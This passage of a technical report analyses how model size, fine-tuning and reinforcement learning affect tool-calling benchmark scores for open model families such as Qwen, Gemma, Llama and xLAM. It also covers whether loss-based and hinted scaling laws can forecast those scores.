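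The levelling off may also come from the benchmark rather than from a limit of larger models. GPT-5 scored 49.1% on single tasks and 5.9% on sessions, below Qwen2.5-72B on both, and nearly a third of its errors were redundant calls. A more capable model can evidently score lower if it calls tools when the annotators would not have, so above a certain level the benchmark may measure agreement with its conventions more than ability.

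### Thinking mode at different sizes

Yu and colleagues tested the Qwen3 models with and without thinking mode.

| Qwen3 model | Task accuracy, no thinking (%) | Task accuracy, thinking (%) | Session accuracy, no thinking (%) | Session accuracy, thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 36.04 | 42.77 | 3.52 | 3.91 |
| 1.7B | 44.04 | 47.07 | 4.30 | 6.25 |
| 4B | 49.02 | 53.91 | 5.86 | 7.81 |
| 8B | 48.14 | 54.30 | 6.25 | 8.98 |
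| 14B | 54.10 | 53.22 | 7.81 | 9.38 |
| 32B | 52.64 | 50.10 | 8.59 | 7.81 |

In the dense Qwen3 models, task accuracy with thinking levels off from 4B. Without thinking, accuracy is about the same at 4B and 8B, then rises at 14B to about what the 4B model reaches with thinking. Thinking adds 3 to 7 points in models up to 8B and nothing measurable in the two largest, 14B and 32B, although Yu and colleagues write that reasoning models consistently do better.

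The 32B model scores 4.2 points lower than the 8B model when both use thinking, which is close to the limit of what chance would explain. One possible cause is a limit on answer length. Where a developer offered an official service, Yu and colleagues used it with its default settings. They ran the other open models themselves and stopped each answer at 512 tokens, a few hundred words. Thinking can easily take longer than that, in which case the model is cut off before it makes a tool call.

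The error counts don't suggest that the limit was the main problem at 32B. An answer cut off mid-reasoning would contain no call, so it would probably count as a refusal. Refusals made up 9.2% of the 32B model's errors with thinking and 10.7% without. At 8B and 14B, their share was 2 to 3 percentage points higher with thinking, so the limit may have lowered those models' scores slightly. Running the thinking models again with a much higher limit would show how much the limit affected their scores.

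These results look different from those of Sinha and colleagues, who found that size still helped Qwen3 models in thinking mode, but the two tests measure different skills. Sinha and colleagues tested whether models could keep adding numbers reliably for longer, and larger models did better. Many of the mistakes in WildToolBench come from misunderstanding what the user wants, for example calling a tool when the model should have asked a question. Qwen3-32B with thinking correctly handled only 37% of the requests that needed clarification, slightly less than the 4B model's 39%.

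### Why the Llama scores in WildToolBench are unreliable

The Llama models in the same test almost never completed a task that required a tool. On tasks that needed one call, the 1B and 3B models scored zero, the 8B model 0.4% and the 70B model 3.5%. All four scored zero on tasks that needed several calls. Their overall task accuracy of 14% to 17% came almost entirely from requests that needed no tool, and the 70B model had the lowest overall accuracy.

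This result is much more likely to come from a fault in the software around the models than from a failure of scale. On BFCL, Llama 3.1 got 68% of calls right at 8B and 78% at 70B. In WildToolBench, refusals made up between 62% and 80% of the Llama models' errors, and the three smaller models made no errors in tool names or arguments. A 1B model that was making calls would sometimes choose the wrong tool. Either the software gave the models tool descriptions in the wrong format, or it failed to recognise most of their calls.

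The model labels are also doubtful, because Yu and colleagues call all four models Llama 3.3, though Meta released the 1B and 3B sizes as Llama 3.2. Even if the software had worked, the scores would probably mix models from different releases.

Scale AI's *Agentic Tool Use (Chat)*, a leaderboard for models that use tools in a chat, has more believable results for Llama 3.1. This report uses a version from early 2025, whose newest dated models are from February of that year.

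| Llama 3.1 model | Score (%) | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 6.09 | ±3.34 |
| 70B | 33.5 | ±6.59 |
| 405B | 40.1 | ±6.84 |

The scores and margins are consistent with 95% intervals on a test of 197 tasks, of which the 8B, 70B and 405B models solved 12, 66 and 79. The gain from 8B to 70B is far larger than chance would explain. The gain from 70B to 405B is 6.6 points with a standard error of about 4.9, so the ranking of the two larger models is uncertain. The score rises by an average of 8.8 points per doubling of size from 8B to 70B, and by 2.6 points per doubling from 70B to 405B.

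The gap between the 8B and 70B models is much wider here than on BFCL, and errors compounding over successive calls explain only part of the difference. If each task were a chain of calls as difficult as BFCL's, the 8B model's score of 6% would correspond to about seven calls, and the 70B model would complete about 16% of tasks. It actually completed twice that. The 70B model may be better at recovering from mistakes, or its advantage on each call may be larger in these tasks than on BFCL.

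### Conversations with a simulated customer

In tau2-bench, the model being tested acts as a customer service agent, in areas such as airlines and telecoms, while another language model plays the customer. The agent has to ask for information as well as call tools. Yu and colleagues argue that the simulated customers behave too perfectly, which makes the tasks easier than real ones.

In the Qwen3.5 family, tau2-bench scores rise steeply with model size and then stop rising. The table combines Qwen's published results for the 4B and 9B models with its figures for the two smallest and three largest models. VITA-Bench is another test of agents.

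| Qwen3.5 model | tau2-bench | VITA-Bench | BFCL-V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 11.6 | – | 25.3 |
| 2B | 48.8 | – | 43.6 |
| 4B | 79.9 | 22.0 | 50.3 |
| 9B | 79.1 | 29.8 | 66.1 |
| 27B | 79.0 | 41.9 | 68.5 |
| 35B-A3B | 81.2 | 31.9 | 67.3 |
| 122B-A10B | 79.5 | 33.6 | 72.2 |

The tau2-bench scores of the five models from 4B upwards are within 2.2 points of each other. Even a test with 500 tasks would have a standard error of about 1.8 points at this level, so the order of these models means very little. A straight line fitted to the three smallest models on the logit scale would not have predicted this plateau, since it forecasts 96% for the 9B model and over 99% for the 27B model.

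The plateau is specific to tau2-bench, whose scores don't reflect the larger models' greater ability. Between 4B and 27B, the VITA-Bench score almost doubles and the BFCL score rises by 18 points. On a general ability index from Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, Qwen3.5 scores 16 at 2B, 27 at 4B and 32 at 9B.

Perhaps the remaining tasks are faulty or very hard. Qwen's developers applied corrections to the airline tasks before testing, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with results on the original version. But a general ceiling near 80 seems unlikely, because Yu and colleagues list a score of 96.7 for GPT-5 on the telecoms part. Training could also be responsible. The developers describe reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) in a very large number of simulated agent environments. If some of these resembled customer service, training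 in them could have brought the 4B model up to the level of the larger ones on this kind of task.

Google's Gemma 4 family, released in 2026, improves over a wider range of sizes. Google DeepMind reports average scores across three areas of tau2-bench. The "effective" sizes of the two smallest models exclude large lookup tables that take little computation.

| Gemma 4 model | Parameters | tau2-bench |
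|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2.3B effective | 24.5 |
| E4B | 4.5B effective | 42.2 |
| 12B | 12.0B | 69.0 |
| 31B | 30.7B | 76.9 |
| 26B-A4B | 25.2B, of which 3.8B active | 68.2 |

Each doubling of size adds 18 or 19 points up to 12B, but only about 6 from 12B to 31B. A straight line on the logit scale through the three smaller dense models forecasts 87% for the 31B model, 10 points too high. This forecast is closer than the one for Qwen3.5, but again the smaller models' scores give no sign of the slowdown.

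The mixture-of-experts model in this family uses fewer active parameters per token than E4B but scores 26 points higher, level with the 12B dense model. An estimate of its score based on active parameters alone would have been much too low, and one based on total parameters would have been too high.

The score gaps between generations are larger than most gaps between sizes. Qwen3.5-4B scores 21 points higher than the older Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has almost 60 times as many total parameters. Gemma 4 E2B scores higher than Gemma 3 27B, which scored 16.2 without thinking. Comparisons between Qwen and Gemma are less certain because each developer ran its own tests, but Artificial Analysis finds the same order on its own index of agent tasks, where Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scores 44 and Gemma 4 26B-A4B scores 32.

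Qwen has released newer models, and *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists 27B versions of Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8. The Qwen3.5 scores are more useful here because they cover seven sizes.

### Longer work without a customer

The Qwen3.5 plateau at 4B also doesn't hold on the hardest technical tasks. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) tested four Qwen3.5 models as agents on reproducing known software security flaws. On the tasks that best separated the models, the 4B and 9B models solved none of their 12 runs. The 27B and 35B-A3B models solved one each, both on the same image-processing program.

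On the easier tasks, the 27B model succeeded in 17 of 18 runs, the 4B model in 14, the 35B-A3B model in 13 and the 9B model in 12. The largest dense model did best, but the 4B model beat the 9B model, and with so few runs even the gap between 17 and 12 could be due to chance. The 35B-A3B model performed like the smaller dense models, which fits its 3 billion active parameters better than its total of 35 billion, but on tau2-bench it had the highest score in its family.

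## How training for tool calls changes the effect of size

Most of the size curves so far compare models as their developers released them, but anyone can train an open model further on examples of tool calls. On tests that resemble those examples, training an 8B model this way can improve results more than switching to a 32B model. Studies disagree on whether the training also narrows the performance gap between small and large models. On unfamiliar formats, some models do far worse than they did before the training.

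### Toolformer and self-labelled data

In *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), a model labeled its own training data. Given a few examples of text containing tool calls, it inserted possible calls into ordinary text. The researchers ran these calls and kept only those whose results lowered the model's loss on the words that followed. For example, in the sentence "400 of 1,400 people, or 29%, passed the test," a calculator result of 0.29 makes "29%" easier to predict, so the call is kept. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the text with the remaining calls.

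"Toolformer" tested training for tool calls on four GPT-2 models, from 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, and on GPT-J, with about 6 billion. Tools generally began to help at about 775 million parameters. Smaller models did about as well without them.

That threshold reflects the models and training of the time. In WildToolBench, Yu and colleagues found that Qwen3-0.6B, which is below the threshold, got 46% of the single-call tasks right.

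### From example conversations to rewards

In many newer methods, a stronger model writes the training examples. *GenesisFunc* uses four steps:

1. The researchers take 1,000 tool descriptions from BFCL.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro plays both the user and the assistant in conversations that involve these tools. Each round produces four candidates, and another copy of the model picks the best.
3. A program checks the format, tool names and required arguments, and GPT-4o checks the meaning. People then review the roughly 5% of conversations that fail these checks.
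4. The model in training learns to reproduce the correct tool calls in the 4,500 finished conversations.

Of these conversations, 500 cover special cases, such as a request that none of the tools can handle. The researchers fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B this way took about 30 minutes on one GPU.

Reinforcement learning can follow fine-tuning or replace it. The model writes several answers to the same request, and a program scores each one. In *GenesisFunc*, an answer gets 1 point for the correct format and up to 3 for content: 1 for the right tool alone, 2 if at least one argument also matches the reference, and 3 if everything matches. Training then makes each answer more or less likely, depending on how it compares with the others:

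$A = (r − m)/s$

Here r is the answer's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that request. If four answers earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, their values of A are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If all four earn the same reward, A is zero for each, and the model learns nothing from the request. A small model therefore can't learn from a request it always gets completely wrong, although a larger model might.

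Reinforcement learning improved Qwen3-8B slightly less than fine-tuning did. On the ordinary tasks in ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools were not in the training data, fine-tuning alone raised the score from 64.9% to 73.6%, and reinforcement learning alone raised it to 73.0%. Fine-tuning on the single-turn and special-case conversations, then using reinforcement learning on the multi-turn ones, raised it to 75.2%. This combination helped most on multi-turn tasks, where the score rose from 65% to 70%. The reinforcement learning runs also used thinking mode and written reasoning, which may account for some of that gain.

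### A flatter curve in Bulgarian

*Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools* (Emanuilov, 2025) provides the clearest case of training reducing the effect of model size. The study fine-tuned three sizes of BgGPT, a family of Bulgarian models based on Google's Gemma 2, on 10,035 conversations about tools to produce the TUCAN models. The test has 120 cases.

| Size | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed (%) |
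|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6B | 50.00 | 78.75 | 28.75 | 58 |
| 9B | 78.33 | 86.67 | 8.34 | 38 |
| 27B | 86.67 | 87.50 | 0.83 | 6 |

The gap between the smallest and largest models shrank from 37 points to 9. The 27B model's gain equals one test case.

Larger models gained less partly because they had less room to improve, but they also corrected a smaller share of their errors. The smallest model gained so much mainly because it never called tools before training. It therefore failed all 60 cases that needed a call and got the other 60 right, for a score of 50%.

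The 9B model had the opposite problem. Before training, it asked for missing required information in only 6 of 20 cases, but afterwards it asked in all 20. Its total rose by only 10 despite this gain of 14, so it must have done slightly worse on the rest of the test. Training improved its decisions about when to call a tool more than it improved the calls themselves.

The test is too small to show how much of the size effect remains. The 8.75-point gap between the smallest and largest trained models has a standard error of about 4.8 points. All six models also correctly answered every case without tools, so a sixth of the test could not separate them.

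The scoring may also understate how much training helped the largest model. Before training, the 27B model often wrote explanations around its calls, and Emanuilov's parser ignored this extra text. With a stricter parser, the model would have started with a lower score and probably shown a larger gain.

The conversations are in Bulgarian, though most of the function descriptions are in English. In English, a small model might already call tools when it should, and so gain less from training. The study also used fewer added weights for the 2.6B model, because its training became unstable with the settings that worked for the larger models.

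### Higher curves for Qwen

The Qwen results show less flattening. In *GenesisFunc*, BFCL scores rise steadily from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-32B both before and after fine-tuning, and the tuned models score highest at every size. *GenesisFunc* concludes that its training adds to the benefit of size without changing the scaling pattern.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B for tool calls improved its BFCL scores more than quadrupling its size would have. Its score rose from 88.6% to 93.3% on non-live tasks and from 77.8% to 83.8% on live tasks, while the untuned 32B model scored 89.9% and 81.1%. However, the comparison favours training because the test uses the same tool descriptions as the training data, although the requests are new.

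*Enhancing LLM Tool Use with High-quality Instruction Data from Knowledge Graph* avoids that overlap. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as a link from the Turing Award to each of its winners. The researchers turned each type of link into a function and combined these functions to create harder questions. To find which universities employ Turing Award winners who work on deep learning, for example, a model has to look up the winners and the deep learning researchers, find the people on both lists, and look up their universities. A program runs the calls on the graph, so the results in the training data don't depend on a model's guesses.

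The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B on 2,000 examples from this dataset, KG2Tool, and tested them on T-Eval. Scores still rose with size after training, and the paper describes the advantage from training as consistent across sizes. The exact scores for the two largest models show a slightly smaller gap:

| Qwen2.5 model | T-Eval before training | T-Eval after training |
|---|---|---|
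| 7B | 77.73 | 84.72 |
| 14B | 81.96 | 87.21 |

The gap fell from 4.2 points to 2.5. Both models gained about 30% of the points they had been missing, so this narrowing is roughly what one would expect as scores approach 100.

Training reduced the 14B model's lead in planning from 13 points to 3, because the 7B model improved and the 14B model got slightly worse. In choosing tools, the 14B model was 3.5 points behind the 7B model before training and 1.5 points ahead afterwards.

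T-Eval's tools differ from the graph functions, so it is a better test of transfer here than BFCL is for *GenesisFunc*. But the training data includes questions about planning, choosing the next tool and reviewing results, much like T-Eval's own, so some of the improvement may come from practice with that kind of test.

The different starting points may explain why TUCAN's curve flattened so much more. Its smallest model lacked the basic habit of calling tools, which training could supply. The Qwen models already made calls, so training had less of this problem to fix.

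### Specialised models in WildToolBench

Specialised training looks less effective on WildToolBench, where half of the tasks need no tool call. The table compares three lines of specialised models with untuned Qwen2.5 models.

| Model | All tasks (%) | One call (%) | Several calls (%) | No tool needed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | about 40 | 36.7 | 13.3 | 90.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.4 | 48.8 | 18.4 | 73.8 |
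| Qwen2.5-32B | 53.0 | 53.9 | 38.7 | 82.8 |
| xLAM-2-1B | 37.7 | 53.1 | 17.2 | 65.2 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 37.2 | 52.3 | 23.4 | 57.0 |
| xLAM-2-8B | 42.5 | 62.1 | 29.3 | 54.3 |
| xLAM-2-32B | 51.1 | 60.9 | 34.8 | 69.9 |
| xLAM-2-70B | 48.7 | 64.5 | 36.7 | 64.8 |
| Hammer2.1-0.5B | 25.5 | 9.8 | 2.3 | 86.7 |
| Hammer2.1-1.5B | 25.9 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 96.1 |
| Hammer2.1-3B | 38.4 | 32.8 | 18.4 | 91.0 |
| Hammer2.1-7B | 46.9 | 40.2 | 21.9 | 94.9 |
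| ToolACE2-8B | 54.6 | 62.1 | 37.9 | 84.4 |

The xLAM-2 models are not a single family in the sense used here, because Salesforce built the 1B, 3B and 32B versions on Qwen2.5 and the 8B and 70B versions on Llama 3.1. The 2.3-point drop from 32B to 70B is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size, and it is also small enough to be due to chance.

The Qwen-based versions allow a fairer comparison. From the smallest model to 32B, accuracy on single calls rises by 8 points for xLAM-2 and by 17 for untuned Qwen2.5, so the specialised models gain less from size on this skill. But overall accuracy rises by about 13 points in both groups, and it is slightly lower for the specialised models at each size.

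Models trained for tool calls lose most of their advantage on requests that need no tool. The 1B xLAM-2 model beats Qwen2.5-1.5B by 16 points on single calls but trails it by 25 points when it should reply without a tool, probably because it calls one anyway. Both differences are well beyond what chance would explain.

Hammer2.1 has the opposite tendency. Its two smallest models rarely complete a call and get most of their points from requests that need no tool. Most BFCL tasks do need one, and *GenesisFunc* lists the 7B version at 88.4% on the non-live tasks, about the same as Qwen3-8B. A good BFCL score therefore doesn't guarantee good results in WildToolBench's less predictable conversations.

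ToolACE2-8B is the best evidence here that training can matter more than size. It scores 6 points higher than xLAM-2-70B and 12 points higher than xLAM-2-8B, which has the same Llama 3.1 base. The two 8B models have identical scores on single calls. ToolACE2 does better on requests that need no tool, which accounts for 7.5 of the 12 points. It also does better on multiple calls and on asking for missing information.

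ToolACE2-8B, a specialised model, solves 37.9% of tasks that need several calls, compared with 33.6% for Qwen3-8B, a general model, with thinking. Yu and colleagues' claim that specialised models do worse than general models on these tasks, which is part of their case that specialised models generalise poorly, is therefore too broad. But specialised models do tend to take less efficient routes. When a task allows several calls at once, xLAM-2-32B finds the most efficient sequence about half as often as Qwen2.5-32B.

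### Reinforcement learning at three sizes

In *One Tool Is Enough*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 7B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 as agents that find the parts of a program that need changing to fix a reported problem. Each agent has one tool, which returns the definition of any named function or variable, and can call it repeatedly before answering.

Half of the reward depends on how well the answer matches the places that programmers changed, and half on the share of tool calls that succeed. The 7B model did better when trained with this combined reward than when rewarded for the answer alone.

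The researchers tested the models on two sets of real software problems, SWE-bench Verified and the Python part of SWE-bench Pro. The scores below measure overlap: the number of places that appear in both the model's answer and the correct answer, divided by the number that appear in either. For example, if each answer names two functions and they have one in common, the model scores one third, or 33%.

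| Test | Training | 7B | 14B | 32B | Gap from 7B to 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, functions | Before | 15.5 | 23.0 | 25.2 | 9.7 |
| Verified, functions | After | 26.4 | 26.8 | 32.3 | 5.9 |
| Verified, files | Before | 41.0 | 53.7 | 59.3 | 18.3 |
| Verified, files | After | 50.6 | 56.4 | 65.8 | 15.1 |
| Pro, functions | Before | 9.2 | 12.0 | 12.9 | 3.7 |
| Pro, functions | After | 12.0 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 5.1 |
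| Pro, files | Before | 28.8 | 41.1 | 48.5 | 19.7 |
| Pro, files | After | 36.4 | 45.1 | 52.4 | 16.1 |

Every model improved with training, and larger models still scored higher on every measure. The gap between smaller and larger models narrowed on three of the four measures but widened for finding functions in SWE-bench Pro. On that measure, the 7B and 32B models both improved by about a third, which gave the 32B model more points because it started with a higher score. SWE-bench Pro is the cleaner test because it came out after Qwen2.5, so its problems are less likely to have been in the models' original training data.

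The choice of training problems may have favoured the smallest model. Zhang and colleagues had the untrained 7B model attempt each problem 16 times and dropped those on which it scored zero every time. This saved computation on problems the 7B model would have learned little from, but may also have removed some that the 32B model could have learned from.

The paper emphasises that its trained 7B agent beats 14B competitors. Those competitors use different software and tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size or training. With the same software, the trained 7B model clearly beats the untrained 32B model on only one of the four measures, finding functions in SWE-bench Verified.

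Better search also had little effect on the final repairs. Training raised the 14B model's overlap on functions from 23.0 to 26.8, but the share of problems it fixed rose only from 14.7% to 15.0%.

### Unfamiliar tools and unfamiliar formats

The claim that training data matters more than size is most convincing when the test is similar to the training data. The usual objection is that a small tuned model has learned particular tools or formats and will fail on others. Results for ToolACE-8B, an earlier relative of ToolACE2-8B, support part of that objection. The first four rows of the table come from *GenesisFunc* and the last from *Enhancing LLM Tool Use with High-quality Instruction Data from Knowledge Graph*.

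| Test | Llama 3.1-8B | ToolACE-8B |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, non-live tasks | 84.0 | 91.0 |
| API-Bank | 48.0 | 56.2 |
| ACEBench, ordinary tasks | 46.3 | 70.3 |
| ACEBench, special cases | 46.6 | 1.0 |
| T-Eval | 75.1 | 28.2 |

The training improved the model's ordinary calls on three benchmarks but almost eliminated its ability to handle ACEBench's special cases, in which the request has missing, malformed or irrelevant information.

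The T-Eval result looks mostly like a formatting problem. The model scored 2 on the test that requires a call in a specified format, but 69 on the multiple-choice test about the results of calls. The original Llama scored 82 on both. The model's BFCL score clearly improved, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed both failures.

Better training data can avoid this. After the *GenesisFunc* fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B improved on ACEBench's special cases (from 76.7% to 83.7%) as well as its ordinary tasks, and its API-Bank score rose from 55.6% to 64.8%. Adding ACEBench's own tools to the training data raised the average of the model's two ACEBench scores from 78.6% to 81.9%. The original training had already raised that average by 8 points, so most of the improvement didn't depend on having seen the tools.

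ToLeaP reports a more negative result. Chen and colleagues retrained ToolLLaMA, a model that learns from more than 16,000 online tools, with Llama 3.1-8B as the base, and tested it on new tools from the same online marketplace. The paper gives the failure rate as 25.7% but also as 28 of 70 cases, which would be 40%. At either rate, the model had not learned a fully general skill. A common mistake was calling a tool without checking the required argument format.

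The results for ToolACE-8B and ToolLLaMA don't show that small size caused the failures, because the comparisons don't include larger models with the same training. A good test would be to train every size of one family on the same data, then evaluate the models on tools and output formats that the data didn't contain. KG2Tool comes closest, with new tools but familiar types of question, and its 14B model still outperformed its 7B model.

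More data doesn't reliably substitute for better data either. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B on 100 times as much data as was used for ToolACE-8B, but results improved by only 5%. They also had models select their own training data. Each model rated its ability to produce the correct answer to each example from 0 to 10, then trained on the examples it rated 5 or higher. This method widened the gap between sizes. It improved the 7B and 8B models but made the 1.5B to 3B models worse, apparently because the smaller models rejected too many useful examples.

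## Forecasting tool-use scores from size, loss and other benchmarks

A line through two models' UltraTool scores missed the third model's score by a dozen points or more in both LLaMA2 and Qwen. Researchers have tried to improve on such forecasts by using a model's loss or its scores on other benchmarks. Some of these methods can be used to rank models or training recipes well. But the main studies don't test how well they predict the rise in a tool-use score as one family gets larger, which is the forecast a developer would most want.

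### From size to loss to score

The usual argument is that adding parameters lowers the loss by a predictable amount, and that lower loss brings higher benchmark scores. The scaling laws for loss cover the first half. For the second half, researchers fit another curve to models whose loss and score they already know, often of this form:

$y = a × exp(c × L) + b$

Here y is the benchmark score, L is the loss on text held back from training, and a, b and c are fitted constants. A developer could train a few small models and use both formulas to calculate the score of a large one.

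Loss may be a poor predictor of success at tool calls, partly because it is averaged over ordinary text, which differs from tool calls. Once a model has started a call, the brackets and field names are close to certain, and success depends on a few tokens, such as the function's name. The average loss may not reflect how well the model predicts those tokens.

Fine-tuning after pretraining also affects how a model uses tools, so two models with the same pretraining loss can use them very differently. Most benchmarks give no credit for a nearly correct call, which can make steady progress look like a sudden jump.

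### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it but larger ones have it, and lists dozens of examples. GPT-3 models below 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction, as did Google's LaMDA models below 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

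By definition, nobody could have forecast these abilities by extrapolating from small models' scores. But the model size at which an ability appears can change. Wei and colleagues warned that better data could lower it, and a year later the 7B versions of LLaMA2 and Qwen both scored far above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU. Toolformer's threshold of about 775 million parameters for useful tool calls did not hold either.

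A flat curve is also weak evidence that larger models will fail. Even at 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its architecture might be the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes GPT-3's developers had proposed.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of the sudden jumps in ability seen as models grow come from how researchers score answers. A model adding two numbers, for example, gets no credit unless every digit is right. According to Quanta Magazine, larger models predicted progressively more digits correctly, and the jump disappeared when the researchers gave partial credit.

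A hypothetical tool call shows the same effect. Suppose a call is 20 tokens long, a model gets each token right with the same probability, and the benchmark requires all 20 to be right. The chance of a correct call is then the per-token accuracy to the 20th power. Suppose also that the per-token error rate halves each time the model becomes four times larger.

| Model size | Per-token accuracy (%) | Average wrong tokens per call | Exactly correct calls (%) |
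|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 60.0 | 8 | 0.004 |
| 4B | 80.0 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 16B | 90.0 | 2 | 12.2 |
| 64B | 95.0 | 1 | 35.8 |
| 256B | 97.5 | 0.5 | 60.3 |

Per-token accuracy improves by less at each step, but the score on whole calls rises from almost zero to 60%. On a test of 1,000 calls, the 1B model would probably get none right and the 4B model about 12.

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of measure. The 16B model actually scores 12%. Extending the exact scores of the 1B and 4B models in a straight line gives 2%, and doing the same on the logit scale gives 79%. Per-token error halved between the 1B and 4B models, and assuming that it halves again gives exactly 12%.

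The tokens in a real call vary in difficulty. If models always got 17 of 20 tokens right and only the other three depended on ability, accuracies of 60%, 80% and 90% on each of those three would give 22%, 51% and 73% correct calls, with no sudden jump. So the jump should be sharpest for long calls with many uncertain values, and weak for a call that needs only a function name and a city.

This effect could explain the rise in LLaMA2's valid-output rate on UltraTool from 19% at 7B to 93% at 13B. The 7B model may have been closer to producing valid JSON than its rate suggests. Checking this would require the probabilities that both models gave to each token of a valid answer, which Huang and colleagues don't report.

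### Jumps that smoother scoring doesn't remove

Wei and colleagues already considered this explanation in 2022. On six tasks with apparent jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved steadily even among small models that scored near zero. They still thought the explanation incomplete, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer that small errors could make wrong. They also couldn't use the loss to predict the model size at which the score would rise sharply.

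*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) provides more direct evidence against scoring as the whole explanation. It plots results on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam against the model's loss during training. Scores stay near chance until the loss falls below a certain value and then start to rise. The turning point remained when the researchers used two measures that give partial credit: the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options.

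Random variation between training runs can also produce a jump in scores from one model size to the next. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when small models were trained on addition many times, changing only the random seed, the results fell into two separate groups. To rule out a scoring effect, the researchers switched to a continuous measure, the model's largest loss on any single token of the answer, and still found two groups. Developers normally release one model per size, so if a 13B model happened to land in the better group and a 7B model in the worse one, the size curve would show a jump that a second training run might not repeat.

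The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside the models during training. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that some real discontinuities could exist, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

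Even where the scoring explanation is right, it only partly solves the forecasting problem. Developers care about the exact score because a call with one wrong token usually fails. Predicting that score from per-token accuracy requires knowing which tokens matter and whether errors occur together. There may also be several correct ways to write the same call, and the probability of one reference answer doesn't include the others.

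### How often loss predicts benchmark scores

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often the formula for predicting scores from loss works. They used an earlier study's results on 46 tasks, including common-sense questions and reading comprehension. Scores improved smoothly and fitted the formula on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

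The text used to measure loss can also change the conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On one common-sense test, the two groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but the models trained on C4 appeared much better when it was measured on computer code. On a test of conversational questions, the same switch reversed which collection looked better. It isn't obvious which text would suit tool calls, which mix ordinary language with something close to code.

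Small changes to a test can also make a trend appear or disappear. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a smooth curve in another, which offered more answer choices and differed in other details. On the yes-or-no test BoolQ, one study found no trend only because its models were too similar in loss.

The 39% figure comes from one collection of models and doesn't cover tool calls, so it isn't an estimate of how often tool-use forecasts would work. Lourie and colleagues say that better methods might overcome some of the problems. Still, their evidence shows that a developer should check whether scores on a particular benchmark follow a smooth trend before relying on that trend.

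Size comparisons within a family avoid part of this problem. A follow-up paper, *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), draws on earlier work which found that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their loss is the same, even if they differ in size or architecture. The LLaMA2 models nearly meet the same-data condition before chat training, but chat training could still introduce differences between the sizes.

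The follow-up also shows that forecasting the loss itself accurately can take many training runs. The researchers fitted scaling laws to models of only 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million. They found no usable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per size. With 64 combinations a law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than large ones. A released family has only one combination per size, and outsiders can't tell how well the developer tuned it.

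### Giving small models hints

Forecasts are hardest when the small models score near zero, because many curves fit near-zero scores equally well. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) address this by making the test easier in controlled amounts. They show the model part of a correct solution, such as the first 30%, or the whole solution with some words hidden. Small models that fail the original test then start to score, and their scores rise smoothly as the hints reveal more of the solution.

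The researchers then fit one curve to all the models and all the hint levels:

$S = max(F, l + (u − l) × σ(b_1 M + b_2 H + b_3))$

- S is the score and H is the amount of help, with H = 0 for the original test.
- M is the logarithm of the model's size or training compute.
- σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.
- l and u are the lower and upper limits of that rise, and F is a floor for models too weak to have started it.
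- The three b values set where the rise happens and how much extra size is worth the same as a given hint.

The forecast of a large model's score on the original test uses the model's size and sets H to zero. Each small model contributes 11 scores to the fit instead of one.

For Qwen2.5 on AIME, a mathematics competition, an ordinary curve through the two smallest models predicted that the 32B model would score nearly 100%. It scored 12%, so the forecast was off by 88 points. The hinted forecast from the same two models was off by 3 points. Across three benchmarks and five families, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

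Those figures exaggerate the benefit for an average benchmark, because Van Adrichem and colleagues left out cases in which every model scored above zero, where the ordinary method has more usable data. They also had several training runs per size in one family. Forecasts using a related kind of hint had a mean error of 3.3 points when those runs were averaged, but 10.2 points with one run per size, which is what released families provide.

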